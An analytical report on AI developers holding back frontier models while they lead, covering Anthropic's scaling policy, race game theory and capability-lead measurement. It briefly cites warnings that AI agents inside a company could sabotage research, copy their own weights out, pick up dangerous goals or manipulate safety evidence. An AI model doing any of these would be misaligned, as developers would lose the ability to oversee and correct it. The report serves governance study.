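# When a leading AI developer holds back its strongest model unless it loses its lead: will the restraint last, and what does it do to rivals?

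## What it means to hold a model back, and the terms needed

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Some of these companies have said they would delay or withhold a very capable model on safety grounds, but only while they are well ahead of their competitors. In this report, conditional withholding means holding back a model, or the development of one, only while a stated condition about competitors holds.

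Suppose a developer finishes a model in January. Testers find the model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company does not want to release it publicly. The company believes its nearest rival needs about six months to build something as capable. So it promises to hold the model back until it can show that the model is safe or until it loses its lead, whichever comes first.

The company is invented, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a roughly similar promise. Anthropic makes its promise conditional because, it argues, the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one stopped while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A company with a long lead avoids this problem for a while, because nobody else is close enough to set the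 pace. But waiting can use up that lead, and how fast it does so depends on exactly what the company holds back.

### Release, internal use and the next model

A frontier model begins as a long training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust an enormous set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text and other data well. Further training turns the result into something that follows instructions, writes code and works through tasks on its own. Staff then test it. If the company decides to sell it, customers reach it through an app or a programming interface and pay by subscription or by use, while the weights stay on computers the company controls. (Some developers publish the weights instead, and then anyone with enough hardware can run the model.)

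The developer uses the model between the end of training and the first sale. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes companies using their best models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The developer in the example therefore has three decisions to make, and "withhold" could refer to any of them.

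The developer can keep the finished model from the public. This release hold costs the company sales. It also prevents rivals from studying the model closely and from training their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. It need not slow the company down, since the company's own researchers can still use the model.

A developer that holds back a model's release must decide separately whether to use the model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The internal use that matters most for a race is AI research. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. A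 developer in that position could hold back a release, use the model to help build its successor, and end the hold further ahead than it began. The hold would also leave the risks of internal use in place. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, warns that AI agents working inside a company could sabotage its research or copy their own weights out of its hardware.

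The option that hurts the leader most is a development delay, in which the company postpones training its next model. The leader stops advancing while its rivals continue, so they may catch up a good deal even if the delay gives them very little new information.

### What a lead is, and who can see it

The leader is the developer with the most capable model, whether or not it has released that model, and a follower is any developer trying to match it. The lead is the time, in months, that a follower would need to match the leader's best model. Months are more useful than test scores here because the promise depends on how long the leader can wait without losing its lead.

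Suppose the company in the example has a six-month lead in January. If it delays all development while its rival keeps a steady speed, the lead falls to three months by April and disappears by July. If it holds back only the release, and the unreleased model makes its research run one and a half times as fast as the rival's, the company makes nine months of progress at the rival's speed by July. The rival has by then just reached the January model, so the lead has grown to nine months. These numbers are made up, but they show how much the lead depends on the kind of withholding. An exit condition is the event that ends the promise, such as no longer having a significant lead. Under the full delay, it occurs by July at the latest, however unsafe the model still is. Under the release hold, it may never occur, in which case the wait ends only if the safety work succeeds.

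All this assumes that somebody knows how large the lead is. A rival can buy access to a released model, test it, read its documentation and see its price, but it cannot see the weights, the training data or most of the methods. It may see nothing of an unreleased model. METR complained that labs can develop models in secret and announce them only on release. The leader has the same problem judging its followers. A follower whose public model is six months behind may have an unreleased one that is only two months behind, so a leader that estimates its lead at six months is comparing a model it knows well with models it has to guess at.

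Hidden models also make restraint harder to maintain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a mathematical model of two profit-seeking firms that each choose how fast to develop. If either gets too far ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. In one version, each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed delay, when the internal model reaches the market. A longer delay makes it more tempting to abandon a shared slow pace, because the firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival finds out.

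### Two games that look alike

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number that stands for how much a player likes an outcome. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* defines a player's best response as the strategy that brings that player's most-preferred outcome given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to everyone else's. The equilibrium is stable because nobody gains by changing strategy alone, but it need not be good for anyone.

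The best-known example of a bad equilibrium is the prisoner's dilemma. The table below uses the payoffs from Osborne (2002), *Nash Equilibrium*, a chapter of a game theory textbook, but replaces the two prisoners with two developers, A and B, who can each wait or race. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

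If B waits, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by waiting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. A should race either way, and the same goes for B. They end up with 1 each, although both would have got 2 if both had waited. Talking beforehand does not change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that promises in this game are "cheap talk", because nothing enforces them. Moving in turn does not help either, because B does best by racing even if A has waited, and A, foreseeing this, races too.

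The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or trust dilemma, differs only in that a player who races while its rival waits does worse than if both had waited. Osborne presents it as an alternative model of an arms race, for countries that would rather not arm if the other side does not.

| Assurance game | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

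Each developer now does best by doing what the other does, so there are two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both race. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the rule that A should wait if its expected payoff from waiting is larger than its expected payoff from racing. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, these payoffs are 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) and 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), so A should wait if *p* is greater than one half. (This calculation treats Osborne's payoffs as amounts, though they only rank the outcomes.) If A's payoff for waiting alone drops from 0 to −2, for example because a developer that falls behind loses its customers for good, A needs to be more than 75% sure that B will wait. In the prisoner's dilemma, A should race however sure it is that B will wait.

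Moving first also works better in the assurance game. If A waits and B can see it, B gets 3 by waiting and only 2 by racing. In this hopeful reading of conditional withholding, the leader shows restraint and the followers find it in their interest to do the same. But B has to see A's restraint, and from outside, a company withholding a dangerous model looks much like one with nothing to release.

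Axios called the AI labs' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, are instead in a trust dilemma, because the dangers are so great that each side would prefer joint restraint even to racing alone. The disagreement is over the payoffs, not the logic of the two tables, and especially over how likely a disaster is and how much of the harm would fall on the racer.

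In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each per round, against 1 each if both are safe. A single round therefore poses no dilemma, because both players do better by racing. Over a whole race, two safe players expect to earn 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Joint safety pays better once the risk of disaster passes about 13%, although players are still tempted to be unsafe in every round.

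Both tables also treat the players as equals, which a leader and a follower are not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one player start ahead and varies the size of the gap and how bad a catastrophe would be. Some combinations led to a race, some to joint restraint, and one to a lopsided outcome that the paper calls Subversion. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The players are states choosing whether to pause work on superintelligence, so the result does not apply directly to companies. Still, a company with a conditional promise has most reason to worry about this outcome, which is stable because neither player has a reason to change course.

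The tables also leave out time, which is central to a promise to wait. Economists account for time by discounting, which means counting a future gain for less than the same gain today. With a discount rate *r*, a dollar that arrives after *t* years is worth *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> dollars now. At 20% a year, a dollar two years away counts for 67 cents; at 5%, it counts for 90 cents. A company that discounts heavily gives much more weight to the sales it loses now by holding back a release than to a disaster some years off. Fudenberg and Koh found that patience favours a slow pace when the danger grows as a race goes on, because a patient firm gives more weight to the high risks that come late. They also found a middle range of risk in which the same two firms, with the same payoffs, could settle into either racing or restraint, as in the assurance game.

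### What there is to find out

The restraint of the developer with the six-month lead is stable if waiting is still its best response in March, when customers are asking for the model and a rival is rumoured to be close. Its restraint may also change how hard rivals work. They may ease off because there is no new product to chase, or push harder because they can catch a leader that stands still. The effort response is the change in a rival's investment and speed that follows from what the leader does, or from what the rival thinks the leader has. Stable restraint can still increase rivals' effort. A company might keep its promise while its followers, having heard that a much better model exists, spend more to reach it.

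Judging a particular promise takes several steps. The first is to establish what the company will withhold, on what condition, and who decides. The second is to estimate the size of the lead, including hidden models, and the value of going first. These determine how tempting it is to preempt, that is, to act earlier than one would like so that a rival does not act first. The third is to estimate how much effort rivals are likely to make, and the fourth is to estimate the risk of disaster, which affects every developer's decisions. Leakage, meaning knowledge of the leader's model that reaches rivals and shortens their path, needs one estimate for a released model and another for a model kept inside the company. The next step is to check the results against the record of 2026, when developers did withhold models. The last is to ask whether the company would keep its word once doing so required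 a large sacrifice.

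## Reading the promise: what is withheld, on what condition and who decides

The invented company held back a model because it was too good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic's written promise about competitors would not cover that case. The promise is in Appendix A of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which lists three scenarios and what Anthropic will do in each. The two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, by which Anthropic means models that greatly speed up AI research. The current text is version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, lists no later version.

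| Scenario | What starts it | What Anthropic promises | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | The argument succeeds, or Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead |
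| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | To match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, with delay as needed | Anthropic catches up with them on safety |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, not necessarily with any delay | Anthropic matches it |

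The first row is the conditional withholding described in the previous section, and nearly every word in that row affects how often Anthropic would have to wait.

### What counts as highly capable

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. It crosses the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

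Dramatic acceleration means double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient in a year, so the effective scale of its training grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would make two years' progress in one, and the effective scale would grow 81-fold. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. More staff or chips must not fully explain the acceleration, and the trend must look likely to steepen further.

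Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. Version 3.0 set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole. The July revision, version 3.4, settled the case where AI tools double the speed of research while a chip shortage halves progress. The overall pace is then unchanged, so the company has not crossed the threshold, even though progress would be half as fast without its models.

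Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI ever faster. That makes sense for a warning sign but fits a promise about leads less well, because a company whose models double its research speed can pull away from rivals that lack such models, whether or not overall progress has sped up.

### Evidence about rivals

Anthropic must also have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It doesn't define "soon" or "competitor", and the condition must hold for all competitors together. If Anthropic gives each of five serious competitors a 10% chance of developing such a model soon, and those chances are independent, it can be only 59% sure that none of them will (0.9 to the fifth power), which few people would call clear evidence.

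So the duty as worded never starts when Anthropic cannot tell where its rivals are. It is much easier to end than to start. The hold lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so Anthropic does not need clear evidence that someone has caught up, and growing doubt about rivals can end it. A promise that leaned towards restraint would have Anthropic wait unless it had clear evidence that a competitor was close.

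Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies, and will then have to use its "best judgment". Anthropic may therefore wait if it strongly suspects that it is ahead, but it is not obliged to.

The wording also gives followers some influence over the leader, probably by accident. A follower that keeps its best work secret denies Anthropic the evidence that would start the hold. A follower that wanted Anthropic to wait would have to show that it was far behind, and companies don't like to tell their investors that. Once a hold has begun, a follower might end it with an impressive demonstration, well before matching the leader's model.

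### What has to stop, and for how long

Anthropic promises to delay "AI development and deployment as needed". On a broad reading, this covers all three decisions from the January example: the release, the internal use and the training of the next model. But Appendix A does not define deployment, and elsewhere in the policy Anthropic refers to both "publicly deployed" and "internally deployed" models. The words "as needed" leave further room for interpretation. If the case for safety depends on keeping thieves away from the weights, Anthropic could argue that it should keep using the model internally to build better defences, which would leave only a release hold in place.

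The delay is supposed to last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of what it recommends for the whole industry. For automated AI research, it recommends that a developer be able to argue that even a team backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The developer should be able to argue the same about malicious insiders, including the chief executive. It should also argue that the model has not picked up dangerous goals in training, and should allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic expects the security requirements to mean roughly SL4, the second-highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

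This could easily take longer than a lead lasts. Suppose the safety work takes *S* months, the lead starts at *L* months, and the company considers a lead significant when it exceeds *M* months. If the company delays all development and its rival progresses at a steady pace, the hold lasts *S* months or *L* − *M* months, whichever is shorter. With a six-month lead and a year of safety work, the company waits five months if *M* is one, and two months if *M* is four. In both cases, it resumes development with most of the safety work unfinished. Anthropic gives no value for *M*. Under a release hold like the one in the earlier example, the lead would never shrink to *M* and the company would wait the full year.

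### Who decides, and who finds out

Anthropic judges all of this itself. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it. The officer also decides questions of interpretation, presumably including what "significant" means.

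The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. But they must approve the risk report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its own models add little to a danger that other developers' models already create. Anthropic could well use this argument to exit the lead clause, since it becomes available once a rival has nearly caught up. The board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the trust, and Anthropic may publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect.

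Appendix A does not require Anthropic to announce when the lead scenario begins or ends. Outsiders would have to infer this from Anthropic's risk reports, which appear every three to six months with some passages redacted. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has already analysed in public. If a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. At least 200 employees see the full text. These people might notice if Anthropic ignored its promise. The outside firm that reviews compliance about once a year probably would not, because it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its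 decisions were good.

Anthropic has to describe how its models compare with competitors' only when it considers the risk from the whole industry high and uses marginal risk to justify continuing. The public is therefore more likely to get an account of Anthropic's lead after the company has decided to go ahead than while it is waiting.

### When rivals are close

If a rival is near, the second scenario may apply instead. It depends on how careful the rivals are, and their distance from Anthropic hardly matters. In effect, Anthropic offers to be as safe as the others are, which can change what a rival wants to do. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, B gets 3 by racing against a developer that always waits. If the developer waits only when B does, B gets 1 by racing and 2 by waiting, so B should wait. This works only if B believes the offer and Anthropic can see what B is doing.

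It also fails if a single developer near the frontier is careless, or is careful but cannot prove it. Suppose three developers are at about the same level, and Anthropic and one other meet the standard but the third does not. The first scenario does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because not all of its competitors are safe. That leaves the third scenario, in which Anthropic should try to copy good and affordable safeguards but need not delay anything. Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for making the promise conditional, so the gap is deliberate.

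In April 2026 Anthropic added a passage to Appendix A stating that its commitments do not stop it from holding back models in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" a pause to improve safety even then. It called this a clarification of what had always been true. The passage makes the commitments a minimum, but a rival deciding how hard to work, or a government deciding whether to regulate, cannot rely much on a company's promise to consider a pause.

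### Why Anthropic rewrote the promise

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, contained a much blunter commitment. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Version 2.2, from May 2025, still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic now describes the old promise as made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

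Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the earlier version on February 24, 2026. It separates plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do from recommendations that it will not commit to following alone. The competitor scenarios in Appendix A connect the two. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that one careful developer cannot make the world safe by stopping, and it also gave three practical reasons for the change.

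The tests were less decisive than Anthropic had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for the most capable models looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

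These reasons have some force, and the old promise was looser than it sounds. Anthropic had left the safeguards for the higher levels largely undefined, so it could have kept its word by choosing ones that were easy to meet. It says it considered this but decided it would go against the spirit of the policy. Openly retreating from the promise is better than setting easy safeguards, or than leaving in place a promise that everyone expects the company to break.

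The timing is less flattering to Anthropic, which changed the terms when they were close to mattering. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, it had announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an older threshold for AI research, but conceded that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Anthropic more or less agrees about the timing. It wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels, though it calls this preparation.

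The new version is also a weaker example for other developers to follow. Anthropic credits the 2023 policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. If every developer copied the old promise, they would all have to stop at the same danger point, whereas the lead clause would bind at most one of them at a time, since two companies cannot both be clearly ahead, and none in a close race.

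A company also has to get ahead before a promise about being ahead means anything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defends the company's position at the front on the grounds that a leader can pull others towards better safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that the strategy works to some extent from behind. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI industry closely, takes up both concessions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and that this is not worth it if the company's safety standards are still far too low.

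The main question is how much good the leader does with its position. The lead clause would add to that good if it caused a real delay at the most dangerous moment. Judging by the wording alone, it would do so only if Anthropic were far ahead and knew it.

### The threshold in November 2026

Whether the clause applies became a practical question in the autumn, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive drafts of the prospectus. On November 2, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for the pace of AI progress. On November 10, it wrote that it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it had not relied on its observations of current models.

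The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Including expected doublings makes sense because a speed-up in research shows in the models only months later, and Anthropic acknowledged in the same filings that it had previously identified an acceleration only after it happened.

The lead clause fits this threshold awkwardly, because a company can cross the threshold through its rate of progress, while "highly capable" describes a particular model. A day before the filing, Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. So Anthropic does not appear to have a highly capable model yet. It may still satisfy the first half of the lead clause, which also covers a model that it "will imminently develop". Zinner points out that the filing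 gives no indication of which future models Anthropic has in mind or when it expects them.

Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and promised further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by November 12.

The second half of the clause looks harder to satisfy. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in his November essay that "US frontier AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

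Anthropic would struggle to get that evidence in any case, because the threshold is hard to apply even with inside access. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's evaluators, who saw a private version, calculated from Anthropic's own figures that it was 1.97, according to Zinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. People with access to Anthropic's internal data could not agree on whether its models had crossed the threshold, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could be sure about OpenAI's or Google's.

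Even so, Anthropic did hold things back that month. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to better secure its weights and improve its alignment work (giving the model the goals and behaviour Anthropic intends). It also adopted a trial rule of waiting 14 days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for research on more capable ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. These measures affect training, internal use and release, the same three things that a broad reading of Appendix A would cover. But Amodei presented them as voluntary steps towards the legislation he wants, and Lotz's account of the delay mentions neither a lead nor the clause about one. Anthropic can therefore end them whenever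 it likes, without having to decide that a rival has caught up.

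## Measuring the lead when the best models are hidden

A developer that promises to wait only while it is well ahead has to measure its lead. For released models this is a fairly ordinary statistical problem, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes most of the data. But the estimates are accurate to within a few months at best, and the leads themselves are only a few months long.

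### From test scores to months

Testers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score from 0 to 100%. No single benchmark can track a lead for long. Early models all score close to zero on a hard one, and a year or two later every good model scores close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together, on one scale. They assume that

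score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise as models pass that difficulty. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce the real results, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

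Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A follower's lag is the time it took to match a score the leader had already reached. In a table that Epoch compiled around the end of 2025, OpenAI's o1, released on December 17, 2024, scores 142.3. The first Chinese model to match it was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, released on July 25, 2025, so the lag was a little over seven months. But DeepSeek's R1 had come within about half a point on May 28, and Epoch's range for R1's score is 138.4 to 143.3. If R1's true score was half a point above the estimate, the lag was only about five months.

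This only works once the follower has caught up. To estimate a current lead, one divides the gap in points by the yearly rise in the best score. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. The record has risen faster lately, from 154 in November 2025 to 174 in November 2026, although Epoch revised its method in between. A five-point lead therefore equals about four months at the older rate and three at the newer one. Both estimates assume that the follower will improve at the leader's rate, but a follower that learns from the leader may improve faster.

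### The gaps between public models

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 on November 9, 2026, beating the previous record held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An earlier issue (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) covers Google's return to the frontier and the gap in cybersecurity. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares models whose weights anyone can download with those whose weights companies keep private.

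| Comparison | Period | Gap | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI behind Anthropic | November 9, 2026 | 5 points, or 3 to 4 months | Gone by November 17 | Bogaart and colleagues |
| Google behind Anthropic and OpenAI | October 23, 2026 | 3 points, or 2 to 3 months | Based on a single new model | Mantell and Stewart |
| China behind the US | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average | Between 4 and 14 months | Epoch AI |
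| Open-weight behind closed | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | 3 months in an October 2025 estimate | Edwards and Emberson |
| Open-weight behind closed, cybersecurity only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Some scores rest on only a few tests | Mantell and Stewart |

The first two rows convert points to months using the two rates above. This conversion is rough, as the open-weight row shows. Edwards and Emberson put the average gap at both eight points and four months, but at 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months.

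The last row matters most to the company in the January example, which needs to know its lead in hacking. That lead may be longer or shorter than its general lead. Measurement is worse for automated AI research, the ability that Anthropic's promise depends on. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are "getting harder to measure".

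Some widely quoted gaps are given in percentages, not months. Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford's annual AI Index that the best Chinese models were 2.7% behind the best American ones, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. A small percentage gap doesn't necessarily mean a small lead, because its size depends heavily on how hard the test is. Ho and colleagues measured progress of 0.55 units a year on their scale, so two models 0.2 units apart are about four months apart. Those two models might score 50% and 73% on a benchmark with an α of 5, but 95% and 98% on an easier benchmark with the same α.

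### Why tests disagree on who leads

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after Fable 5.2. The two were roughly level at the top of the ECI, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real tasks from Epoch's work. Other tests separate them, but in different orders. Artificial Analysis combines a range of evaluations into its Intelligence Index, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable first and Astra second. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested both on 206 very hard tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, and Astra scored 19.3% to Fable's 16.4%.

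Google's position is even less clear. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops an AI index reshaped by hidden tests* (Linford, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the Intelligence Index in late October. By November 17, Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra but still close to them. On Kan and colleagues' tasks, it scored only 10.9%. In November, a Google executive could therefore have argued that the company was level with the leaders or that it was well behind, citing a respectable test for either claim.

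Part of the reason is that models are good at different things. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it by three points in software engineering. An index averages such results, so the winner depends on how many tests of each kind it includes. Developers that choose their own tests have even more freedom to influence the result. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counted 19 on which K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 12 on which it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

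Safety filters also distort the scores. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra come with classifiers, programs that block requests that look dangerous, and a blocked task counts as a failure. Kan and colleagues therefore published a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment and gives partial credit for unfinished work. OpenAI still came first, and they think either ranking is defensible. The filters are a problem for a promise about dangerous abilities because they block tasks in the same fields where a lead would call for restraint, so the public scores there understate the company's capabilities.

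Statistics can help with the noise inside one index. In the autumn Epoch switched to a Bayesian method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, recommends it because its uncertainty estimates are better justified and it allows direct comparisons between models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169, but the new method gives a 72% chance that Astra is more capable. It gives a 99% chance that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, which scored 166 in October. So a gap of about three points can be clear evidence of a lead on Epoch's mix of tests, though it doesn't show whether that mix is the right one.

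### What the companies have inside

All these comparisons use released models, but the promise concerns the best model each developer has, released or not. The true lead is the gap between the public models, plus the leader's unreleased progress, minus the rival's. Suppose the leader's public model is four months ahead of the rival's, the leader's unreleased model is three months ahead of its public one, and the rival's unreleased model is five months ahead of its public one. The true lead is 4 + 3 − 5, or two months. The leader knows its own unreleased progress and can estimate the gap between the public models, but it has to guess the rival's unreleased progress.

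The correction for hidden models can be as large as the lead itself. On November 9, Anthropic's public lead over OpenAI was three to four months, and eight days later it was gone. OpenAI must already have had GPT-6.2 Astra, or most of it, when Anthropic set the record, because it did not do several months' work in eight days. Google's best recent score rose from 157 in early September to 166 with Gemini 4 Argon, which it released publicly on October 13. That gain took about six weeks to appear, but it equals at least five months of progress at the frontier's recent speed.

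The companies have started to publish a little about their hidden models. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross a limit until they understand and can monitor their models well enough.

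Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, where it practises solving problems and is rewarded for success. According to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), the other two are that a company can change its loss by changing how it trains or tests a model, and that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier.

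The first two drawbacks also rule out loss as a measure of leads. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap of more than a year of progress. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so judging by loss would have put the weaker model ahead. Each company also measures loss on its own code. As oaoage notes, one can compare how fast two companies' loss curves fall, but not which company's loss is lower.

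Kaplan's charts also contain three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Pachocki's chart also included an unreleased OpenAI model from November. Both companies had a better model than the ones they were selling, but the two charts do not show whose was better. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe Anthropic's version of the ECI, which draws on internal tests. Anthropic can use it to place its own hidden models on a capability scale, but it can't run those tests on a model inside OpenAI.

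Developers have a commercial motive for secrecy. Pachocki, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), acknowledged that publishing the losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's stated reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

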